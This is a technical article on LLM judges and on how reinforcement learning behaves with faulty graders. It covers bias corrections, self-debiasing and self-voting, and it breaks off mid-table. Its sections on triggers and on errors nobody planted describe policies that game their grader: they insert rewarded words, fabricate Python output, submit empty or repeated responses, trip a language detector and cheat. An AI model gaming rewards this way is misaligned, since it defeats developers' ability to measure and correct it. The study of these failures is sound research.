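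Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overrated the human-labeled responses:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on the labeled set)

In the example, the judge passed 210 of the 300 labeled responses and people passed 200, so the judge's pass rate was 3.3 points too high and the corrected estimate is again 67%. The margin falls to ±4.9 points because this method avoids the division by J that magnifies every error in the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly, and reduces the margin to ±4.3 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference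 is more precise than Rogan–Gladen with large samples. However, Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### When the error rates change

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge overrates the new responses by as much as it overrated the labeled ones. That assumption can fail just because the policy improves. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge passes 60% of responses when half are right, so its pass rate is 10 points too high. When 80% are right, it passes 78%. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 68%, which is 12 points too low, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Labeling new responses from the improved policy would fix the problem for both methods.

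But the Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they don't when a policy learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Suppose a policy is right 67% of the time before and after training, but learns to write wrong answers in a style the judge tends to pass, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.7 to 0.4. The observed pass rate rises from 70% to 80%. Correcting with the old error rates makes this false improvement larger, with accuracy appearing to rise from 67% to 83%.

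*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Mistral Large judged exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points (95% range) | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
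| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

On biology, Gemma had a small lead, but the shared correction reported a large lead for Qwen, with a confidence interval far from the true gap. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still reported a lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

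Sometimes the correction produces an impossible value. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates from a full test set to easier subsets of it, and 30 of 35 corrected scores came out above 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Most wrong corrections will fall between 0% and 100%, so they are easy to miss.

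*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method under better conditions. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 hand-labeled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97. The paper then applies the correction to 65,704 pairs and acknowledges that this assumes both rates were constant across all of them.

Correcting the pass rate also doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. In the study of recommenders, one judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out and shifted the pass rate by only 4 points. All 24 errors would affect training, because it uses the individual verdicts.

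### Ask the judge to correct itself

Yin and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce bias without retraining the judge. One adds a warning about a particular bias to the prompt. The other, self-debiasing, asks the judge to examine its first verdict for that bias and then decide again. Self-debiasing improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points for Gemma on length. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts became slightly less consistent when the order changed.

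For invented authorities, the warning worked better:

| Right answers chosen | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

In its reviews, Claude often noted that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that the first verdict was unbiased. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of Claude's 106 wrong verdicts, while the warning corrected 62.

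Yin and colleagues suggest that developers don't need to know the bias in advance, which is true for order but not for length. A general request to look for "any systematic bias" worked nearly as well as naming the order bias. But naming the length bias raised Claude's accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6%, and the general request raised it only to 94.8%.

A bigger problem is that the tests for tone, formatting and authority always put the tempting feature on the wrong answer, so a judge that marked down every citation would have scored perfectly. Some of the improvement may therefore be a new bias against these features, and a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to leave out genuine sources. A fair test would also put the feature on right answers.

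*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a method with a mathematical guarantee that changes that shouldn't matter, such as changes in formatting, rarely move a judge's scores by more than a chosen tolerance. The method makes such changes and measures how far the scores typically move. It then shrinks all the scores towards a common value and adds random noise. To keep the movement below 0.5 in 99% of cases, the typical movement after shrinking has to be below 0.5/√200, or about 0.035.

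The paper tested four older judges on 500 difficult chatbot questions. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61–99% with the judges' own original rankings, and the correlation was above 80% for most combinations of judge and bias. Because the comparison didn't use human rankings, a high correlation shows only that the method preserved most of a judge's original ranking, including its mistakes. The paper also gives the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another, so it is unclear how strong a guarantee the results support.

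The guarantee is less useful for training than it sounds. The theorem holds for any amount of noise below a limit, however small, so the guarantee comes mainly from shrinking the scores. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change a biased ranking, and GRPO undoes the shrinking when it divides by the standard deviation, so only the added noise would remain. The first step is still useful on its own, because a judge whose scores change a lot when only the formatting changes is a poor choice of grader.

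## Predict what reinforcement learning will do with a faulty grader

Two papers with seemingly contradictory titles tested reinforcement learning with faulty graders. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write Python while reversing the grader's verdicts 30% of the time. It finished about 2 points behind a model trained on correct verdicts. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on maths problems with wrong answer keys. It finished 8 to 10 points behind a model trained with correct keys.

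Both results can be right because the teams introduced different kinds of error. The first team reversed verdicts at random, while the second filled the answer keys with the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi find that most apparent contradictions in this literature disappear once you separate the kinds of error. The titles also exaggerate the difference. When only 10% of the answer keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points.

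### Random flips

*Rate or Fate?* derives how fast GRPO should learn from a grader that makes random errors. In the simplest case, with p as the share of the policy's responses to a question that are wrong:

change in p per step = −η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether wrong responses become rarer or more common. Under the formula, the policy learns nothing from a question it never gets right. With a perfect grader, learning is more than a hundred times slower on a question with a 1% success rate than on one with a 50% success rate.

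The paper tested the prediction on about 10,000 Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and averaged five runs for each setting.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
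| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training improved the model when J was above zero, had almost no effect when J was zero, and ruined the model when J was just below zero. In theory, every run with a positive J should eventually reach the same accuracy if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind. With a training budget fixed at that length, a developer using a noisier grader would have ended up with a worse model.

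The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because GRPO divides by σ. At 12.8% accuracy, a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs gives few rewards, so σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is 1.6. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong programs has a σ of 0.44, so J/σ is 0.7. These figures assume large groups, and the difference is smaller with the eight responses per problem used here. According to the same formula, the order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time. Random false positives are therefore more harmful than random false negatives on hard tasks, but not necessarily on easy ones.

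The most quoted result comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which flipped the rewards for some questions, giving every wrong response 1 and every right one 0. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, training failed.

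Another experiment in the paper makes this tolerance less impressive. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. The model still peaked at 70.2%, so most of the climb from 5% didn't depend on checking which answers were right. Checking them correctly added only 5.6 points, and the flips removed 3.8 of those.

The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, even though J was still 0.4 and the formula therefore predicts slower learning rather than a collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning, a plausible explanation that the formula doesn't cover.

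### Flip a whole group or one response

Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they expected individual flips to do little except make rewards sparser. Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of flip and found the opposite. They trained two models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed. The table gives the best scores with 10% of verdicts flipped.

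| | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Reversed for the whole group at once | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Reversed for individual responses | 0.864 | 0.866 |

Flipping every grade in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, 80% of the signal remains on average, which is the value of J. Individual flips can be worse because they can create a signal where there should be none. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are right, which becomes common as the policy improves. Their advantages are all zero, and flipping the whole group leaves them at zero. But if only one grade is flipped, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so training strongly discourages a right answer. With a 10% flip rate per response, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flip.

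The evidence for this difference is weak, since most of the runs with individual flips used only one or two random seeds. Even the main result is less precise than the title suggests. At 20% whole-group flips, the 95% range for the change in score is from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the test set has only 90 problems.

### Wrong answers in the key

Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which repeat the same mistake whenever a question comes up.

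Researchers tested this kind of error with a dataset of supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written to maths problems. They found that 16.4% of the answers were right, usually because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, with its own wrong answers as the key. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition problems in AIME and AMC. Training on the wrong keys did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

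Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to a question, 12, in 40% of its attempts, 15 in 30%, and various other numbers in the rest. If the answer key wrongly lists 15, training makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. The policy already makes this mistake, so it doesn't have to discover anything. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". In practice, the policy's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones.

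The loop also narrows the range of problems the model can solve. The model trained on wrong answer keys still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model when each had several.

Random numbers in the answer key did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. With such a key, a right answer earns nothing, and a wrong one earns a reward only when it happens to match the random number. GRPO may make this worse, because if only one response in a group of 16 matches, it gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each right response gets when the key is correct and four of the 16 are right.

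The share of wrong keys isn't comparable with a flip rate, though. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted. Flipping 70% of rewards would give a J of −0.4 and make a model worse. With a wrong key, the right answer gets no reward, but neither do most wrong answers, so the correct keys can still guide training. Llama got worse on maths and science, and Qwen on graph problems, when at least 50% of labels were corrupted. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests it was memorizing the corrupted labels.

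Zhu and Kang's other experiment is closer to what a developer would face, because it involved natural errors by human annotators and much larger models than most of this research. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

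### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when the policy can influence the errors. Their task was adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly. They planted one error at a time in the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The questions were new at every step, so the models couldn't memorize answers. The table gives accuracy on another 500 questions, graded without the planted errors.

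| What the checker gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of displaying formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
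| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and the formatting error mostly caused delay. With the formatting error, the models first dropped the format that the checker rejected, then learned arithmetic as usual. A delay can still leave a model with a worse result when training stops after 500 steps, as OLMo's 80.0% shows.

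The 10% tolerance and "Certainly" caused plateaus. With the tolerance, the models soon learned to get close to the right answer, and by about step 50 the checker accepted nearly every wrong response. Learning stopped because every response in a group earned the same reward, but the models kept what they had already learned. With "Certainly", Qwen still solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, almost the same as after clean training.

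"Python" caused collapse. The models wrote Python code, which nothing executed, and made up its output, rather than just inserting the word into an otherwise normal solution. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one response gave −33.054. After this training, Qwen solved 4.0% of problems in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before any training.

### Conditional advantage

Both words earned a full reward every time, so the checker's error rate can't explain why one was so much worse. Egashira and colleagues explain it by what usually accompanies each word. Their measure, conditional advantage, is the average true advantage of the responses that contain a trigger t:

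C(t) = sum of true advantages of responses containing t / number of such responses

Take the earlier group of 16 responses, 4 of them right, where each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose five responses contain "Certainly", and three of those are right:

C = (3 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 5 = +0.81

Within one group, C is the accuracy of the responses with the trigger minus the overall accuracy, divided by the standard deviation. For example, (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 0.81. If five responses contain "python" instead and all are wrong, C is −0.58.

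If a trigger has a positive C, rewarding it also reinforces some of the behaviour that leads to correct answers, until every response gets a reward. If C is negative, the policy learns a worse way of answering, and once most responses contain the trigger, correct answers no longer get any extra reward.

To test this, the researchers picked dozens of three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. They trained a separate model for each one, with a checker that accepted any response containing it. They describe four of the runs in detail:

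| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Both phrases with a positive C led to a plateau. The other two phrases had almost the same negative C but opposite results. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. Presumably the model became accurate before the phrase could spread, and by then using the phrase added little reward.

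The measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training. But it won't give a precise cut-off, since each phrase was tested in only one run and the starting frequencies all fell within a narrow range. The measure also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the error that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

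### Small changes to the error

Narrowing an error can make it more harmful. Egashira and colleagues cut the tolerance in half so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Suppose the right answer is 100. If the checker accepts 90 to 110, a policy that isn't sure of the answer does best by aiming for 100. If it accepts 100 to 110, the policy does better by aiming for 105, because an answer even slightly below 100 gets no reward.

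By contrast, a checker that rejected every response in English, and so nearly every right answer at first, only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that caused errors in the language detector. The policy can still learn despite false negatives like these because it can avoid them by changing how it writes its answers. If a checker rejected every answer on some topic, however it was written, the policy would learn nothing about that topic.

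An error is also less dangerous when it occurs less reliably. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models ignored the word and learned almost normally. At that rate, a response with "python" earns 0.5 on average, so solving the problem earns more reward once the policy is right more than half the time.

A correct grader can help even if it is too expensive to use at every step. Using one for a single step in every 10 turned the plateaus into delays. "Python" still caused a collapse at that rate, and preventing it took a correct grader at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty grader then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the correct one.

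### Errors that nobody planted

Real graders have several faults at once, and nobody knows in advance what triggers them. Gupta and Joshi's survey is the best guide to these cases. They searched for work published up to September 2026 and recorded, for each study, what kind of errors the grader made and what happened in training.

Policies find triggers by themselves. One AI judge tended to approve responses that opened like a chain of reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of the policy's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed when trained with a judge that gave only pass or fail verdicts, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seed, so one successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

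Other faults stay harmless for a long time. Incomplete unit tests for MBPP raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false positives didn't spread over 800 training steps. In a study that planted eight biases in an AI judge, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. Policies took longest to exploit the biases least connected to the task.

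Training before reinforcement learning can make a rare trigger more common. When researchers trained six models on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained cheating, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A developer who measures a trigger's frequency should therefore use the model that is about to enter reinforcement learning.

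The grader's overall accuracy only weakly predicts how reinforcement learning will change the policy. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet when Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions, they found only a small difference between the policies trained with 85% and 75% accurate reward models. The policy trained with a 65% accurate reward model was clearly worse.

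Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early on and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, so a developer who checked only for false negatives would have missed the problem. The researchers did only one run per judge and didn't identify what the policy had learned to exploit.

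### Why random rewards sometimes help

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. J was zero, so the model should have learned nothing, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

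Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping explained why random rewards improved Qwen's maths results. Clipping in GRPO, which is different from the gradient clipping described earlier, usually limits how far an update can raise or lower the probability of a word, often to 20% either way. A word with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%, while a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards push both words up as often as down, so the limit holds back the unlikely word more. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of code, which happens to suit maths problems.

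Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore created new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, learned erratically with random ones and collapsed when the rewards were inverted.

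*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It calculates that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal, and it finds gains in models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the model's strength. An accurate model writes few wrong responses, so random rewards have few mistakes to reinforce. The paper also argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's. But that wouldn't rule out leaked test problems, and the paper notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination from MATH.

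Later evidence suggests that contamination is only part of the answer. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped both Qwen and Llama on certain logic tasks the models were already good at, but didn't help on tasks that suited them badly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. They trained two of these versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The number of rewarded mistakes was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

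However, these gains depend heavily on chance. In a separate test of the later version, four of eight runs reached 59% to 78% accuracy from a start of 13.5%, and the rest did far worse. Across twelve versions from the last phase of OLMo-2's original training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but the averages are a fairer measure because picking the best run requires the correct answers, which training with random rewards was supposed to make unnecessary.

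Nobody has settled the cause. In the meantime, a developer who finds that training with a noisy grader raises Qwen's scores on a well-known maths test should repeat the training with random rewards, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. If the scores rise about as much, the grader probably wasn't responsible for the gain.

### What to expect from a given error

The predictions in the table below come from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The rows on triggers are based mainly on an arithmetic task from Egashira and colleagues, although they saw the same three outcomes with a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for tasks that take an AI agent many steps.

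To use the table, a developer has to suspect a particular trigger, count how often it appears before training, and compare the accuracy of responses with and without it. This comparison can require many labels because the difference may be small. For the four phrases above, accuracy probably differed from the average by only about 5 to 11 points. If a trigger appears in 10% of 300 labeled responses, the accuracy of those 30 has a margin of error of about 15 points. Labeling 300 responses that all contain the trigger reduces the margin to about 5 points.

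| Error | Frequency at the start | Link to success | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, J above zero | Any | None | Delay, and lower accuracy if the budget is fixed |
| Random, J at or below zero | Any | None | No learning at zero, collapse below it |
| Rejects right answers with a feature the policy can avoid | Any, even near 100% | Any | Delay |
| Rejects all right answers on a topic | Any | Any | No progress on that topic |
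| Wrong answer key with the model's own mistakes | Any | Negative | Accuracy falls as the share of wrong keys rises |
| Accepts wrong answers with a trigger | Common | Positive | Plateau |
| Accepts wrong answers with a trigger | Common | Negative | Collapse |
| Accepts wrong answers with a trigger | Rare | Positive | Usually a plateau, as the trigger spreads |
| Accepts wrong answers with a trigger | Rare | Negative | Usually close to clean training |

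## Check whether the judge is independent of the model it trains

In most experiments so far, the policy learned to exploit a grader whose faults stayed the same. But if the grader's scores depend on the policy, each mistake the policy learns can make the next scores worse.

A judge can depend on the model it trains (the policy) in three ways. The policy may grade itself, for example by treating its most common answer as the right one. The judge may be a separate model built from the same starting model as the policy, or one that developers retrain on the policy's outputs. Or the policy's outputs may become training data for later models, which then learn the same biases. Developers can't detect any of this from the scores alone, so they have to find out where the judge and its training data came from.

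### A simple model of the loop

The following formula illustrates how such a loop behaves. It isn't fitted to any data. A round is one cycle of scoring responses, training on the scores, and preparing the judge or the data for the next cycle. The bias is the systematic error in a round's scores:

bias next round = g × bias now + c

Here c is the new bias that enters each round, such as raters' preference for length, and g is the share of the current bias that comes back. If g is below 1, the bias settles where it reproduces itself, at c / (1 − g). With c = 1 and no bias at the start:

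| g | Bias after 5 rounds | Bias after 20 rounds | Final bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | No limit |

After five rounds, a loop whose bias will settle at 10 looks much like one whose bias will never settle. Small changes in g also have a large effect when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final bias to 20, the same effect as doubling the bias added in each round. If g is above 1, the bias grows until it reaches a hard limit, such as the judge accepting 100% of wrong answers.

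The value of g depends on how strongly training amplifies a bias and on coupling, the degree to which the judge's scores depend on the policy's own outputs, beliefs or confidence. If one point of bias in the scores produces 1.5 points in the policy's outputs, and 60% of that returns in the next scores, g is 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. With no coupling, g is zero. An independent judge can still have a large bias that the policy can exploit, but training the policy doesn't change the judge.

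### A model that votes on its own answers

When a maths problem has no answer key, a developer can have the policy write 16 answers and reward those that match the most common one. If the most common answer is right, all 16 rewards are correct. If it is wrong, the grader makes two kinds of mistake: it rewards every response with that answer and refuses every right one. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, write the share of wrong rewards in that case as:

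reward error = share with the most common answer + share with the right answer

Here is how one question might develop during training:

| Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other answers, all different | Average reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 19% | 25% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Between the first two rows, the policy only becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Its accuracy doesn't fall, but the reward error more than doubles. A developer watching the average reward would see steady improvement.

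The first row also shows why this method can look safe at the start. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right when training began, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and so weren't rewarded. As the policy's answers converge, more of the wrong ones match the majority and are rewarded.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that they do converge, as long as the most common answer stays the same and every step makes it more likely. Each step moves the policy towards one that multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The odds keep growing because the reference in this proof moves along with the policy. In the earlier case, the reference was the fixed starting policy, so the penalty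 stopped training at a balance point. On one maths problem, the majority answer's share rose from 13% at step 1 to 39% at step 10, 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50.

In the paper's next experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training with the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the model's own reward kept rising. In one run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

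Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed. One rewarded probable responses, and because every extra word lowers a response's probability, the model's answers became too short. Two others rewarded certainty about each next word, and the model learned to repeat itself. Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

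The paper tested whether such training corrects mistakes by training the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence-based reward. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

### Small sets of problems

The evidence against self-voting is weaker for small sets of problems. In the same paper, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The runs with 32 and 512 problems had the same outcome with all three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of a maths competition, without their answers, raised accuracy on those problems and on a different competition. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition.

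In a harsher test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model settle on those wrong answers, but its scores on both competitions still improved. The paper suggests that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. The policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

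That explains the lack of harm better than it explains the gain. As with the random rewards described earlier, training may have strengthened useful habits the model already had. Better test scores therefore don't prove that the votes were right.

Average accuracy can also hide damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models whose accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose during self-voting. Across the three, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added it for only 0.7%.

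### Measure the coupling

Tan and colleagues propose measuring reward noise, skew and coupling in a model that rewards itself. Measuring noise and skew requires correct answers for at least a sample of questions, but measuring coupling doesn't.

reward noise = average of |reward used − true reward|

coupling = 1 − average of |reward used − reward from the policy's own vote|

skew = (total under-reward / total over-reward) − (share of right responses / share of wrong responses)

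Reward noise measures how wrong the rewards are. Coupling is 1 when the rewards are identical to those the policy would have given itself. Skew compares the grader's errors with those random flips would produce. If half the responses are correct, random flips would deny reward to as many correct responses as they reward incorrect ones. In that case, a grader that denies reward to 30 correct responses and rewards 70 incorrect ones has a skew of 30/70 − 1, or −0.57. A negative skew means that rewards for incorrect responses make up a larger share of the errors than they would under random flips.

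When the policy's majority answer is right, a perfect grader agrees with the vote every time and its coupling is 1, so high coupling isn't always a fault. Developers should therefore measure coupling on questions where the majority is wrong, although they need correct answers to find those questions. In the second row of the voting example, where the majority is wrong, a perfect grader would still agree with the vote that the seven other answers deserve nothing, so its coupling would be 7/16, or 0.44. A grader whose coupling is close to 1 on such questions is repeating the policy's mistakes.

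Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on artificial arithmetic problems with known answers. They added errors to correct rewards and separately varied the amount of error (noise), its direction (skew) and its dependence on the policy's own predictions (coupling). As noise increased, learning slowed and final accuracy fell until training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, errors that followed the policy's predictions did substantially more harm than errors that didn't. Coupling also strengthened learning when the policy's majority answer was right, which is why self-voting can work well at first.

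Over-reward did more harm than under-reward at the same total noise level. Denying reward to a right answer weakens the push towards it. Rewarding a wrong answer also weakens the push towards right answers, because it raises the group average, and it makes the wrong answer more likely. Under majority voting, the rewarded wrong answer is the most common one, so it is likely to win the next vote as well.

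In a second experiment, they trained on majority votes and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false positives helped slightly more than correcting every false negative. This comparison exaggerates the difference per error, because majority voting produces many more false positives than false negatives. But the experiment with equal noise also suggests that false positives do more harm, so a developer with few correct answers should probably use them to check responses that the grader accepted.

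### An ensemble of related models

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to pool the answers of several models in one vote. By default, they use two copies of the same starting model and train them on different questions. When the copies agree confidently, the reward is close to all or nothing, but when they disagree, minority answers get partial credit. When confidence in the majority answer is low, the method also trains on fewer of the responses that give it. At the end, the developer merges the copies into one model.

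| Average accuracy | Six maths competitions and tests | New arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
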